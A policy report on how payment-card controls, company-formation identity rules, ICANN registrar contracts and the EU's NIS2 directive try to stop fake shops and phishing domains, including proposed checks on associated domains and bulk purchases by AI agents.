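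From November 2011, owners of counterfeited brands made targeted complaints, and McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 of these complaints. In nearly all cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days. To see what the sellers did next, the researchers compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had gone out of use without a complaint.

| Next order from the same seller | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
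|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 5 of 48 (10%) | 67 of 185 (36%) |
| Different bank | 33 of 48 (69%) | 84 of 185 (45%) |
| No successful order | 10 of 48 (21%) | 34 of 185 (18%) |

Complaints evidently pushed sellers out of their banks, but they barely changed the share who could no longer take payments. The small increase came from sellers of pirated software, for whom 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further successful order, compared with 8 of 44 without. For pharmacies the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so a complete stop was slightly less common after a complaint. The numbers are small, and this was not an experiment, because brand owners chose their targets.

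Persistent complaints probably explain the difference between pirated software and pharmacies. One large software company complained about every seller of pirated software and then about each new account they opened, which gave even banks that specialised in risky merchants a reason to refuse them. One network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A week after his first pessimistic post, a forum member wrote that all the software networks had closed. Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and complaints about them were less comprehensive.

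Sellers forced to change banks lost money even if they stayed in business. They lost sales while they looked for a new bank, and probably forfeited reserves that often exceeded $1 million. A test purchase cost investigators a few tens of dollars.

In response, two pharmacy networks demanded identity documents from buyers to keep out investigators. An advertiser for one of them complained that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. People buying pills from a spammer have unusual reasons to withhold identification, but the complaint shows that customers may leave when a seller asks for it. According to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

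### Whether firms ask for identity at all

Card networks and brand owners had money at stake in the spam campaign, but company-formation agents, who set up and sell companies, usually lose nothing when a customer turns out to be a criminal. International standards still require that somebody be able to trace a company to its real owner.

A field experiment called Global Shell Games tested whether company formation agents comply with customer identity rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports both rounds. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers wrote to nearly 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company and asked which identity documents they had to provide. They made 7,146 approaches, randomly varying the customer's nationality and the wording of the email.

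About 60 percent of the approaches got no reply. Of the agents who did reply, 22 percent offered a company without asking for any identification. The resulting "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. It was about 11 worldwide and more than 25 in offshore financial centres, but only about 10 in the rich OECD countries that had promoted the rules. In the United States, 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without identification.

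Obvious warning signs had little effect. According to BYU News, only hints of terrorist financing and mentions of the US tax authority made agents more careful. Agents were, on average, more willing to bend the rules for customers who hinted at corruption.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Agents offered an untraceable company in 10 percent of cases, up from 8.7 percent, and the share who asked for properly certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two groups of agents differed, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign that a decade of stricter laws improved behaviour. In the first round, agents in countries with stricter rules on paper complied more often, but the rules explained only about 17 percent of the variation between countries.

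An email exchange shows only what an agent says it will require, and some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. But an agent that expects to ask for a passport has little reason to tell the customer that it isn't required.

In *Banking bad?*, the same team (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) set up real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies suggested a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they barely distinguished between the two groups, if at all. The amount of money the customer offered also made little or no difference. The researchers suggest that staff follow fixed routines instead of weighing each case.

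An earlier version, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. About three quarters of banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry sent beforehand, so silence may not have been a way of rejecting risky customers. More alarming customers, such as those who insisted on secrecy, did get more refusals. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies requesting documents did not say they had to be the real owner's, so an employee's or hired representative's might have been enough.

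These results concern the first contact with a bank, and a compliance team might examine a completed application more closely. They still weaken the claim in DNSRF's *Lessons from KYC in the Banking and Finance Industry* that banking has shown customer checks to work. The post cites a 70 percent drop in malware-based scams in Singapore after banks tightened their checks, but the banks also added anti-malware features to their apps, which may explain much of the drop. The post also notes that more than $230 billion in suspicious payments passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, when the bank was already required to know its customers.

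### Refusing whole groups of customers

A firm that bears losses and earns little per customer can find it cheaper to refuse a whole category of customers than to check each applicant. Supervisors call this *de-risking*. McCoy and colleagues noted that many banks would not accept online pharmacies, pornography sites or multi-level marketing businesses at all. The bank experiment is consistent with this, since banks refused the most alarming customers more often instead of asking them more questions.

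An honest business in a category that payment firms refuse cannot improve its chances with better documents. EU law gives consumers, including asylum seekers and people without a fixed address, a right to a basic payment account, but a shop has no equivalent right to accept cards. Registrars would be more likely to de-risk, meaning to refuse whole groups of customers, if they had to bear large losses. A registrar that earns a dollar or two per customer would have a strong reason to stop selling in countries whose identity cards it cannot read.

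### How fake shops still collect money

Fraudsters can get an acquirer to approve a real or plausible merchant, such as a gift shop, and then send a fake shop's payments through that merchant's account. This is called *transaction laundering*. McCoy and colleagues found a seller of pirated software taking payments through the account of a car-hire agency in Spain. They also describe criminal middlemen who register shell companies, open accounts for them and sell others access to the accounts.

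Each merchant account carries a code for the type of business, and a cruder trick is to use the wrong one. When McCoy and colleagues began their study in 2010, nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments had the right code. After Visa classed pharmacies as high-risk in 2011, sellers began to pose as grocers and cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study about 70 percent of payments had the wrong code. Investigators can expose both tricks with a test purchase, since the card statement shows which merchant received the money, so fraudsters work hard to spot test buyers.

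People hired to open payment accounts pass the identity check, as hired company directors do, then hand over the login or forward the money. The payment firm can still notice when ten supposedly unrelated merchants send their revenue to one bank account.

A fraudster can also avoid cards by asking for a bank transfer, which usually has no chargeback. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer, but an account in the name of Thornby & Daughter Ltd would pass. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that gave the fraudster an account has a direct reason to look at its customer more closely.

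Cryptocurrency removes the acquirer, but many customers won't use it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that attacked websites for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its use of PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. According to McCoy and colleagues, sellers of pirated software who tried Bitcoin also failed. A fake shop would probably have the same trouble, since a request for Bitcoin would put off most shoppers.

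### What registrars and hosts could copy

Registrars and hosts differ from payment firms in most of the ways that made payment controls effective.

| | Acquirer or facilitator | Registrar | Hosting provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per customer | A share of every sale | A small yearly fee, often a few dollars | A monthly fee, or nothing on a free plan |
| Loss if the customer is a fraud | Refunds, network fines | Usually the unpaid fee at most | Usually the unpaid bill at most |
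| Information after sign-up | Sales, refunds, disputes | Registration patterns, complaints, blocklists | Files, traffic, logins, complaints |
| Alternative suppliers | Thousands of banks, but few for high-risk sellers | About 900 for generic endings in 2011 | Thousands |
| Fraudster's cost of switching | Days or weeks, and any money held in reserve | Minutes and a few dollars | Little time or money |

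Full liability would be hard to extend to registrars. A registrar that sold Thornby & Daughter a £10 domain could not sensibly insure itself against a £36,000 loss, and it sees none of the payments that might reveal the fraud. It would have to raise prices sharply or refuse many honest customers. A registrar is most like a company-formation agent, which also sells a cheap product, has thousands of competitors and loses nothing when its customer commits fraud. Many agents ignored the duty to ask for identification, so a similar duty on registrars would need inspections and penalties to have much effect.

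The complaint system is easier to copy. Card networks do not expect an acquirer to recognise every fraud at sign-up, but they give it a deadline to investigate complaints and raise the cost of ignoring them. A registrar or host could meet such a deadline without knowing its customer's passport number. But a complaint about a website is weaker evidence than a chargeback, because a chargeback comes from a cardholder whose bank can see the payment, while anyone, including a competitor, can report a website.

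Registrars could also use something like a reserve, taking a refundable deposit on each new domain and keeping it if the domain proved malicious. An honest shopkeeper would lose the use of the money for a few months. Like the cost of an identity check, the deposit would deter a phisher with hundreds of domains far more than someone running a single Christmas fraud, and it could put off customers in poor countries.

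Shared lists of banned customers would be less useful to registrars than to acquirers unless registrars also verified identity, because a banned fraudster could return with a new name and email address. Registrars could share details that are harder to replace, such as payment-card fingerprints and phone numbers, with a proper way to appeal against mistakes. Shop platforms that also act as payment facilitators are in the best position to check customers, since they must already identify the merchants who take payments through them. They could check whether a verified merchant's other websites sell what the merchant said it would sell.

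## Registrars' duties under ICANN contracts

Registrars already have to check some details about anyone who buys a name under a generic ending such as .com or .shop, though they check far less than payment firms do. This duty comes from a contract, because ICANN is a non-profit and cannot make law. ICANN's agreements with generic registries require them to sell only through registrars it has accredited. To be accredited, a registrar must sign the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, whose current version dates from 2013. If the registrar breaks it, ICANN can publish a breach notice, suspend the registrar's right to sell new names, or end its accreditation, which stops it from selling names under any generic ending.

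ICANN can change the agreement by negotiating amendments, which registrars approve by vote. New duties can also come from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body in which registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users write policy for generic domain endings. Once ICANN's board adopts a policy, every accredited registrar must follow it, including those that opposed it.

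These rules don't apply to .de, Germany's country ending. Engineers assigned .de and many other country endings to national operators before ICANN was founded in 1998, and those operators still make their own rules. DENIC, a cooperative of domain companies, decides what a .de registrant has to prove. A registrar that sells Thornby & Daughter both a .com and a .de therefore has to follow both ICANN's rules and DENIC's.

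### A working mailbox within 15 days

The 2013 agreement requires registrars to carry out both validation and operational verification. For validation, the registrar checks every required field and, where practical, whether the street and postcode belong to the town. For verification, it sends a code by email, text message or phone call, which the registrant must return. The registrar has 15 days from registration to complete both steps, according to *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar must verify the details by hand or suspend the domain.

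The agreement does not require a passport, an electronic identity or a company number, so Thornby & Daughter would pass the check. The registrar does not have to verify the same contact details again unless it has reason to doubt them, so a phisher with 500 domains may need to answer only one email.

The domain can work throughout the 15 days. Three in ten of the attacker-created domains that Mashood and Nabeel could date were discovered within a week, so many attackers could ignore the message and still finish their attacks before the deadline. The Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN, wants registrars to complete the check before a new domain goes live. It repeated this request in October 2026 after ICANN's meeting in Bali, citing studies that link earlier checks with less abuse. Registrars agreed to keep discussing the deadline, but Domain Brief's *CENTR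 wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* reports that they remain sceptical and want more evidence from country-code domains.

An earlier deadline would stop attackers who never answer the email, but it would hardly trouble one with a working mailbox.

The agreement does let a registrar suspend or cancel a domain if the registrant deliberately supplies false details or ignores the registrar's questions about them for more than 15 days, since either breaks the terms of registration. If the real occupant of Thornby & Daughter's supposed address complained, the registrar would have to look into it. But somebody has to notice the false address first, and the public can no longer look up most registrants' addresses.

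### Who can see the registrant's details

Registrars began hiding most personal data in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. ICANN's Registration Data Policy, in force since August 2025, made that temporary arrangement permanent. Registrars still collect the data, but anyone who wants to see the hidden fields must request them and give a reason. The registrar has up to 30 days to answer and can refuse.

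Governments have pressed for a faster procedure in emergencies. ICANN (2026) reports that its board has agreed to a 24-hour limit for urgent requests from authenticated sources, though the policy still needed amending in the spring. "Urgent" covers threats such as imminent danger to life, so a defrauded buyer would still wait the ordinary 30 days, and the name they received might be false.

A customer who uses a *privacy service* remains the registrant but publishes substitute contact details. A *proxy service* becomes the registrant and lets the customer use the domain. The 2013 agreement makes the proxy service liable for harm done with the domain unless it names the customer within seven days to someone with reasonable evidence of that harm. ICANN's board approved a plan to accredit privacy and proxy services in 2016. A team was still meeting to put the plan into effect, according to the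 April minutes of the GNSO Council (2026), which manages the GNSO's policy work.

### The 2024 duty to act on abuse

Until April 2024, ICANN's Registrar Accreditation Agreement required registrars to investigate abuse reports and "respond appropriately". They could do this without taking anything down. Registries and registrars voted for stricter wording, which took effect on 5 April 2024. When a registrar has actionable evidence that a domain is being used for DNS abuse, it must now promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a similar duty but can meet it by passing the case to the registrar.

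These contracts define DNS abuse as only malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a false site), and spam that delivers any of these. Evidence is actionable if it gives the registrar enough information to reach a reasonable judgement, whether it comes from an outside report or the registrar's own monitoring. The contracts don't define "promptly" as a fixed number of days.

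Many synthetic fronts fall outside the contract's five kinds of abuse. The fake UPS page counts as phishing, and a Blocknovas site that infected job applicants would count as distributing malware. But Thornby & Daughter only takes money and sends nothing, which is fraud but not on the list. The invented New York lamp boutique and the AutoBait blogs aren't covered either. A page like BogusBazaar's, built to capture card numbers, comes closer to phishing. Registrars can still suspend fake shops under their own terms. The contract requires them to review well-founded reports of illegal activity from the police and similar authorities within 24 hours, but it does not require them to take the shop down.

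Some registrars go further for particular companies. Murphy (2026), who covers the domain industry, reports that the registrar group Newfold settled a lawsuit with Meta in September, partly by making Meta a "trusted notifier" with a fast route to takedowns. A company whose brand fraudsters imitate can negotiate for that, but the Thornby name belongs only to the fraudster, so it has no legitimate owner to do so.

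In the first six months, ICANN's compliance staff opened 192 investigations, according to ICANN's *New Report* (2024). ICANN says this work led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains and the removal of more than 350 phishing sites. Those numbers are small compared with the problem. In one week of September 2025, blocklists added about 4,000 newly registered generic domains a day. But ICANN's staff only step in where a registrar seems to have failed, and registrars handle far more cases themselves. Namecheap and its sister company Spaceship received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 and confirmed 116,871 of them, Murphy reports. These figures count support tickets, so the number of domains could be higher or lower.

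In 2024, the registry for .top, a cheap domain ending popular with abusers, received the first notice ICANN sent to a registry under the new rules. The registry took almost a year to satisfy ICANN, and later told it that its new systems had dealt with more than 100,000 abusive domains. According to ICANN, abuse reports for .top began to fall in April 2025.

ICANN first ended a registrar's accreditation over DNS abuse in August 2026. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) describes the case of Trustname, an Estonian registrar that advertised itself as "bulletproof". Its customers' domains impersonated banks and a tax agency, and it left them up for weeks until ICANN intervened. ICANN sent it four breach notices in 78 days, when three in a year are enough to allow termination. NetBeacon sees the case as proof that ICANN can enforce its rules.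 Trustname can no longer sell domains under generic top-level domains, but ICANN cannot stop it from selling country-code domains if a country's registry accepts it. Trustname's remaining customers keep their domains and move to another registrar at no extra cost. The new registrar will have to deal with any phishers among them.

### When one bad domain leads to others

Suppose a phisher opens one account, buys 200 domain names that imitate parcel companies, and puts a fake payment page on the first. If someone reports that page and the registrar suspends the domain, the registrar has met its duty, even though the phisher still has the other 199 names.

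In early 2026, the GNSO set up a working group on this problem. Its members include registrars, registries, governments, businesses and civil society. The GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, makes eight preliminary recommendations. They would require a registrar that finds a domain being used for abuse to look for related domains, which the group calls an *associated domain check*.

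The same actionable evidence that already obliges a registrar to act also triggers the check. The abuse need not be ongoing, so a phisher could not escape the check by taking the page down. The registrar may begin the check before or after it suspends the reported domain. Compromised domains don't trigger a check, so the registrar has no reason to examine the other domains of a customer whose site was hacked.

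The registrar must then carry out a "reasonable investigation" of information it can reach in the normal course of business, such as account records, its own technical systems and abuse reports. Under the draft, registrars could not be required to obtain or generate other data. They would not have to start collecting identity documents or exchange information with other registrars. If a registrar sells through a reseller, the reseller can investigate. The group does not expect the registrar to review every domain it manages; the effort should fit the evidence and the seriousness of the abuse.

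The registrar decides which names are associated by considering signs that the same person or campaign is behind them. No single sign is conclusive, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | In the phisher's case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same account or registrant | One account bought all 200 names | A web agency or reseller buys for many clients |
| Same proxy service | The service's name hides the phisher's | Thousands of unrelated customers use the service |
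| Same nameservers, the machines that direct visitors to a site | The phisher set up one pair for the campaign | The registrar gives every customer the same default pair |
| Similar names | "parcel-fee" with 200 different numbers | A company protects variants of its brand |
| Registration at nearly the same moment | A script placed the orders | An honest customer's script placed them |

An association is only a reason to look at a domain. The registrar still has to find out whether the domain is being used for abuse, and the draft is unclear about how this applies to the phisher's 199 spare names, most of which may have no content yet. The second recommendation refers to whether associated domains "are used" for abuse. The explanation of the first refers to finding domains registered for the purpose of abuse, but it also rejects predictions of future abuse as a trigger. A registrar that reads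 the recommendation narrowly could leave the empty names alone until a victim loses money.

Under the safeguards, registrars are to obey privacy law, use only the personal data they need and avoid assuming that domain names with a feature in common belong to the same person. The draft gives registrants no right to appeal when a registrar suspends their domain. It requires the registrar to act "promptly" but sets no deadline. Some members wanted a precise limit, but most thought any single number would be too long in some cases and too short in others. Registrars would have to keep a written description of their procedure and enough records to show ICANN that they did the check. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

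The group fully agreed on eleven of the thirteen recommendations and pieces of guidance. The committee that represents individual internet users objected to the guidance on safeguards and the recommendation on measuring results.

#### How often malicious domains have neighbours

An October 2026 study by ICANN's technical staff helps show what such checks could find. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* describes the method. The researchers took new generic domains that had appeared on blocklists in late September 2025 and searched public technical data for associated domains. They looked for names bought from the same registrar at nearly the same time with the same nameservers, or names that began using the same server on the same day, and then kept those with similar spellings. They found at least one associated domain for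 56.4 percent of the reported ones.

That supports the idea that abusers buy domains in groups. For each reported domain, the strictest method, which allowed at most five seconds between registrations, found an average of 2.32 others that were not on any blocklist at the time. However, a large share of these came from one campaign that registered algorithmically generated six-character names in bursts of up to several thousand. Without that campaign, the number of new finds per reported domain falls from 2.53 to 1.54 for commercial blocklists, and from 4.39 to 0.99 for free ones. Some of the new finds may have belonged to innocent customers.

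Registrars could do better than the researchers because they know which account and payment card bought each name, but the work would take staff time. If Namecheap spent 15 minutes on a separate check for each of its 116,871 confirmed reports, it would need about 29,000 staff hours a year, or roughly 16 full-time employees. The real figure should be lower, since many reports would concern the same account and software could do some of the work.

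#### After the public comment

The 40-day comment period ended in late September 2026. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, written a few days before the close, found broad support for the checks and repeated calls for limits. Fatima Cambronero, commenting as an individual, wanted the policy to distinguish between evidence that starts a check, evidence that links another domain to it, and evidence that justifies action against that domain. The group representing internet service providers asked ICANN to count false positives, appeals and reinstatements when it reviews the policy.

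Nothing has taken effect since. The working group met again in Bali in October, but CircleID's *ICANN87 in Bali Puts DNS Abuse and New gTLD Implementation in Focus* described the sessions as continuing policy work. The group still has to write a final report, which the GNSO Council and then ICANN's board must approve. An April 2026 timetable on ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* scheduled the final report for September 2027.

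Even when the policy applies, a registrar will not know who its customer is. A phisher can open an account as easily as before, and will lose the account's other domains only after one has been used to cause harm and somebody has reported it with good evidence. A careful phisher could also spread the 200 domains over 50 accounts at five registrars. Each registrar would then see ten accounts under different customer names, and the draft gives it no way to see the other forty. An identity check at sign-up would strengthen the later search, because the registrar could look for the same person behind several accounts, unless the phisher had hired a different person to open each one.

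### Bulk purchases and AI agents

Customers can buy domain names through a registrar's website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software place orders directly. Web agencies and domain investors use APIs for ordinary work, but criminals use them too. INFERMAL, a study for ICANN of what attracts abusers to a registrar, found far more abuse where registrars offered free API access.

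In December 2025 the GNSO Council approved a second policy process on this subject, to begin once the work on associated domains had advanced far enough. The motion describes adding friction for new customer accounts, which would have to earn trust before they could use bulk-buying tools (GNSO Council, 2025). This check would come before any harm, unlike the check for associated domains.

Murphy read a first draft of the second group's instructions in July 2026. The draft had dropped the focus on APIs and referred neutrally to registration "at scale". It does not mention AI agents, but Murphy thinks its writers clearly had them in mind. It leaves open how many names count as "at scale" and how a customer would show "basic trustworthiness". Murphy expects ICANN to approve a policy at the end of 2027 at the earliest, with the rules taking effect perhaps a year later. The rules would bind resellers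 as well as registrars.

The limits would probably not affect an agent that buys one domain name for its owner's knitwear shop, or perhaps an agency whose agent orders forty names through an account with several years of clean history. They would mainly affect an agent that opens a new account and immediately orders 300 names, whether for a phisher or for a start-up that builds shops for small traders.

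OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) raises a related objection, that the signals in the study of associated domains (same registrar, same nameservers, registrations seconds apart) look much like ordinary automation. OSIR is a registrar that markets itself to AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound. As more honest customers leave the ordering to software, speed and regularity will be weaker evidence of intent, and registrars will have to rely more on who the customer is and what the sites do.

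AI agents also weaken existing checks. The 2013 agreement relies on a registrant answering an email or a phone message, and an agent with access to a mailbox can do that in seconds. An attacker's agent could open 300 accounts, each with its own mailbox, and buy one domain name from each. A limit on the number of names per new account would achieve little unless the registrar could tell from the payment card, network address or an identity document that one person controlled all the accounts.

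Responsibility for a domain name bought by an AI agent depends on how the agent's operator arranges the sale. If an AI site builder collects its users' details and passes them to a registrar, it will normally count as a reseller, and the registrar is responsible for its compliance. If the builder registers the names for itself and lets users build on them, it is the registrant and takes on a registrant's liability. The registrar then has only the builder's details, as with a proxy service.

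### What the parties want

Governments have pushed hardest for new rules. In June 2025 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) asked for policy on bulk registration and associated domains, and the American representative questioned expanding the domain system while phishing was so common. ICANN is now preparing for possibly hundreds of new top-level domains, and in its communiqué of 26 October 2026 the GAC asked for rules on associated domains before the first of them goes live. The GAC also wants registrars to share information with each other, which would address phishers who hold accounts at several registrars. The communiqué contains no formal consensus advice, which ICANN's board would have to answer.

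Briefing papers for governments at the March 2026 meeting in Mumbai list further gaps. For example, according to the GAC paper on DNS abuse, registrars have no duty to check identity even when a registration looks suspicious.

The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which represents commercial users of the internet, supports mandatory checks on associated domains with a time limit, safeguards and a way for registrants to seek redress. The August draft included the mandatory check but no time limit or right of appeal.

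Registrars accepted the draft's main obligations, perhaps because it lets them decide how to investigate. But *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, by CENTR, the association of European country registries, reports that registrars and non-commercial users both resisted calls to shorten the work on associated domains, because the public needed time to comment. Registrars and registries also see no need for a contractual duty to hear appeals against suspensions.

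Civil society groups care most about registrants' ability to challenge a suspension. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argued in CircleID's *Looking Ahead* for a narrow policy and clear ways to challenge suspensions, possibly developed through a separate policy process. CENTR's policy director, Polina Malaja, also wants registrants to have a right to object when a registry or registrar suspends a domain without an order from an authority. She favours risk-based checks of registrants' data, so that registries don't treat every customer as a possible criminal. The GNSO Council has not decided whether to begin a policy process on appeals.

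Other critics think associated domain checks are too narrow. In *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, Carlos Alvarez of the security firm ZeroFox and David Hughes, who heads a coalition that campaigns for accountability online, welcome the checks but also call for a ban on short-term domain leasing. A customer who rents a name for a few days may never become its registrant, in which case a check on the registrant would reach only whoever leased it out.

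#### Identity checks for risky bulk purchases

One proposal combines the governments' interest in identity with the second policy process by requiring KYC only for high-risk bulk purchases. A new customer could still buy a name or two with a working email address, but would have to show a document or a company registration before buying 300 at once. Verification would therefore depend on risk, as measured by the size of the order and the age of the account.

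Checking only bulk orders makes much more economic sense than checking everyone. Suppose a document check costs the registrar $2. That might be the whole profit on a single name, but it adds less than half a cent per name to an order of 500. The registrar would also check few shopkeepers, since most need only one or two names. A check would make it more expensive for phishers to start again after each suspension, as losing a merchant account did for the spam networks.

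The rule would miss fronts that need only one domain name, such as Thornby & Daughter and probably Blocknovas. Phishers could also order 49 names if the limit were 50, so registrars would have to count purchases across linked accounts, using much the same signs that identify associated domains. Since Trustname ignored even complaints about fake bank sites, ICANN could not rely on every registrar to check passports carefully.

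## Registrant verification required by law: NIS2 and national rules

Laws can require proof of identity, which ICANN's contracts don't, and can cover country-code domains as well as generic ones. In December 2022 the European Union adopted NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that mostly concerns essential services such as energy and health care. Article 28 covers domain registration data.

NIS2 is a directive, so it doesn't bind companies directly. Each member state has to write it into national law, a step called *transposition*, and may set stricter rules. A registrar's duties therefore depend on which country's law applies to it.

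### What Article 28 requires

Article 28(1) of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data in a dedicated database, with due diligence and in line with data protection law. They don't need the registrant's consent because collecting the data is a legal obligation.

Paragraph 2 lists the minimum data: the domain name, the registration date, and the registrant's name, email address and phone number. If somebody else administers the domain, the database must also include that person's email address and phone number. The list does not include a postal address, date of birth or company number.

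Paragraph 3 requires "verification procedures", which registries and registrars must publish. The DNS Research Federation points out that the directive doesn't define them. The only guidance is in the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles. Recitals help with interpretation but create no duties. According to recital 111, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 Database of domain name registration data* (2022), checks should be proportionate and may come before or after registration. The recital also says firms should verify at least one means of contacting the registrant and use electronic identification as far as possible. In a country that copied the directive word for word, a registrar that already emails a code under ICANN's agreement could argue that it does enough.

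Paragraph 4 requires registries and registrars to publish data that aren't personal, which mainly means companies' details. Recital 112 suggests publishing at least the company's name and phone number, and its email address if that doesn't identify a person. *NIS2* (Petersen, 2024), a presentation by the official who chaired the member states' work on registration data, adds that registries and registrars must publish company names even if they contain a person's name. The public record would therefore include Thornby & Daughter Ltd but not a fraudster who registered as a private individual.

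Under paragraph 5, registries and registrars must reply within 72 hours to a lawful, reasoned request for hidden data from a "legitimate access seeker", compared with up to 30 days under ICANN's policy, though they can still refuse. Access seekers can include police, cybersecurity teams and anyone else with a right to ask under EU or national law. Under recital 112, access should be free. CENTR's *Member States guidance on NIS 2 Article 28* (2024) argues that the directive itself gives nobody a legal basis for obtaining personal data, so applicants must find one in another law. A defrauded customer of Thornby & Daughter would probably need a lawyer to work out whether another law provided that basis.

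Paragraph 6 says that these duties must not lead firms to collect the same data twice. *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* (Moynihan, 2024) describes two readings. On the first, only one firm asks the registrant for the data, then passes them to the other firms in the chain, each of which must meet all the duties. On the second, passing the data along also counts as collecting them, so the firms should avoid holding several copies. eco, the German internet industry association, notes that the paragraph could be read as covering every firm in a registration, down to a reseller's own reseller. The choice of reading affects who pays. Since NIS2 was adopted, the registry for .org and the large registry operator Identity Digital have stopped holding registrants' details, which leaves more of the work to registrars and resellers.

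Article 28 also sets no penalty. According to Moynihan, the directive requires member states to fine firms for failures in security or incident reporting, but leaves fines for bad registration data to each state.

### Who has to comply

The duties apply to registries, registrars and agents acting for registrars, such as resellers, privacy services and proxy services. Many other NIS2 rules exempt small firms, but Article 28 applies regardless of size, so it covers a one-person web agency that resells domain names to its clients.

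Resellers can have their own resellers, in a chain of any length, and the registrar may not know the later ones exist, according to a comment to the European Commission published on ICANN's community site. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, warned that if a customer uses a proxy service, an access request might produce only the service's contact details. It asked national lawmakers to require disclosure of the customer behind the service.

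Hosting providers and AI site builders have Article 28 duties only if they sell domain names or act for a registrar. Article 28 therefore does not cover a shop on a builder's free subdomain.

Firms outside the EU must comply if they offer services there. According to recital 116 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a firm may meet this test if it takes orders in a European language or currency not used in its own country, or if it mentions European customers. Having a website that Europeans can open isn't enough. A non-EU firm that must comply has to appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves, and that state then supervises it. If it appoints nobody, any state where it offers services can take legal action against it.

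### The Cooperation Group's advice

The NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states coordinate their work on the directive, published recommendations on Article 28 in September 2024. Taylor and McCarthy summarise them in *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance*. The group recommends that firms validate every new registration and renewal, and confirm that both the email address and the phone number work. Identity verification, preferably electronic, should apply only to medium- and high-risk registrations, and those domains should also be checked periodically afterwards.

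This risk-based verification depends on how well a firm judges risk. The group refers to industry best practice and "predictive algorithms", which leaves the choice of warning signs to registries and registrars. An algorithm might flag 200 misspelled bank names, but it would have little basis for flagging a single harmless-looking domain name for a knitwear shop.

The group also recommended a 24-hour procedure for urgent data requests, such as when someone's life is in danger. Firms that refuse a request should give reasons. States could choose to let private bodies, such as those that enforce trademarks, request data too.

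CENTR welcomed the limit on identity checks and the advice not to apply the new rules automatically to existing domains. It objected to checking both the email address and the phone number, because checking one is enough under recital 111. It also opposed giving trademark enforcers access, since the directive's purpose is network security. The advice isn't binding on member states.

### How Germany checks .de registrants

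Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect on 6 December 2025. DENIC, the .de registry, introduced the rules in two phases, according to heise's *NIS2 implementation*.

The first phase changed what the public lookup service shows. For a company's domain, it now shows the company's name, address, email address and phone number. For a private individual's domain, it shows only the registration date and the responsible registrar. The registrar must label each registrant as a private individual or an organisation, which gives fraudsters a reason to claim to be private individuals. DENIC also began to record phone numbers and gave registrars a year to add those missing from older records.

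The second phase began on 14 April 2026. DENIC now assesses the risk of every new .de domain, and of existing ones when the registrant's details change or the domain moves to another provider. DENIC's *Processes, Checks and Risk Assessment* sets out three levels.

| Risk level | Does the domain work at first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Nothing more |
| Suspicious | Yes | Quarantine if the provider doesn't verify the registrant in time |
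| High | No, it goes straight into quarantine | Deletion if the provider doesn't verify the registrant in time |

A domain in quarantine stays registered, but DENIC removes it from the domain name system, so its website and email stop working.

Suppose the fraudster registers a .de name for Thornby & Daughter on 10 November and DENIC rates it suspicious. DENIC asks the member that manages the domain to verify the registrant's name, address and email address. DENIC doesn't contact resellers, so if the fraudster bought the name from one, the member passes the request down the chain. According to IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026), the member has 24 days. DENIC then emails the registrant directly and allows five more days. Without a successful check, the shop would go offline around 10 December, after a month of Christmas sales. The fraudster would then have 83 days to supply proof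 before DENIC ended the contract. After a short grace period, anyone could register the name.

Under this timetable, a Christmas shop would lose some of its best weeks. The timetable would still be too slow to stop most phishers, as is ICANN's 15-day limit, and only the high-risk level stops them in time.

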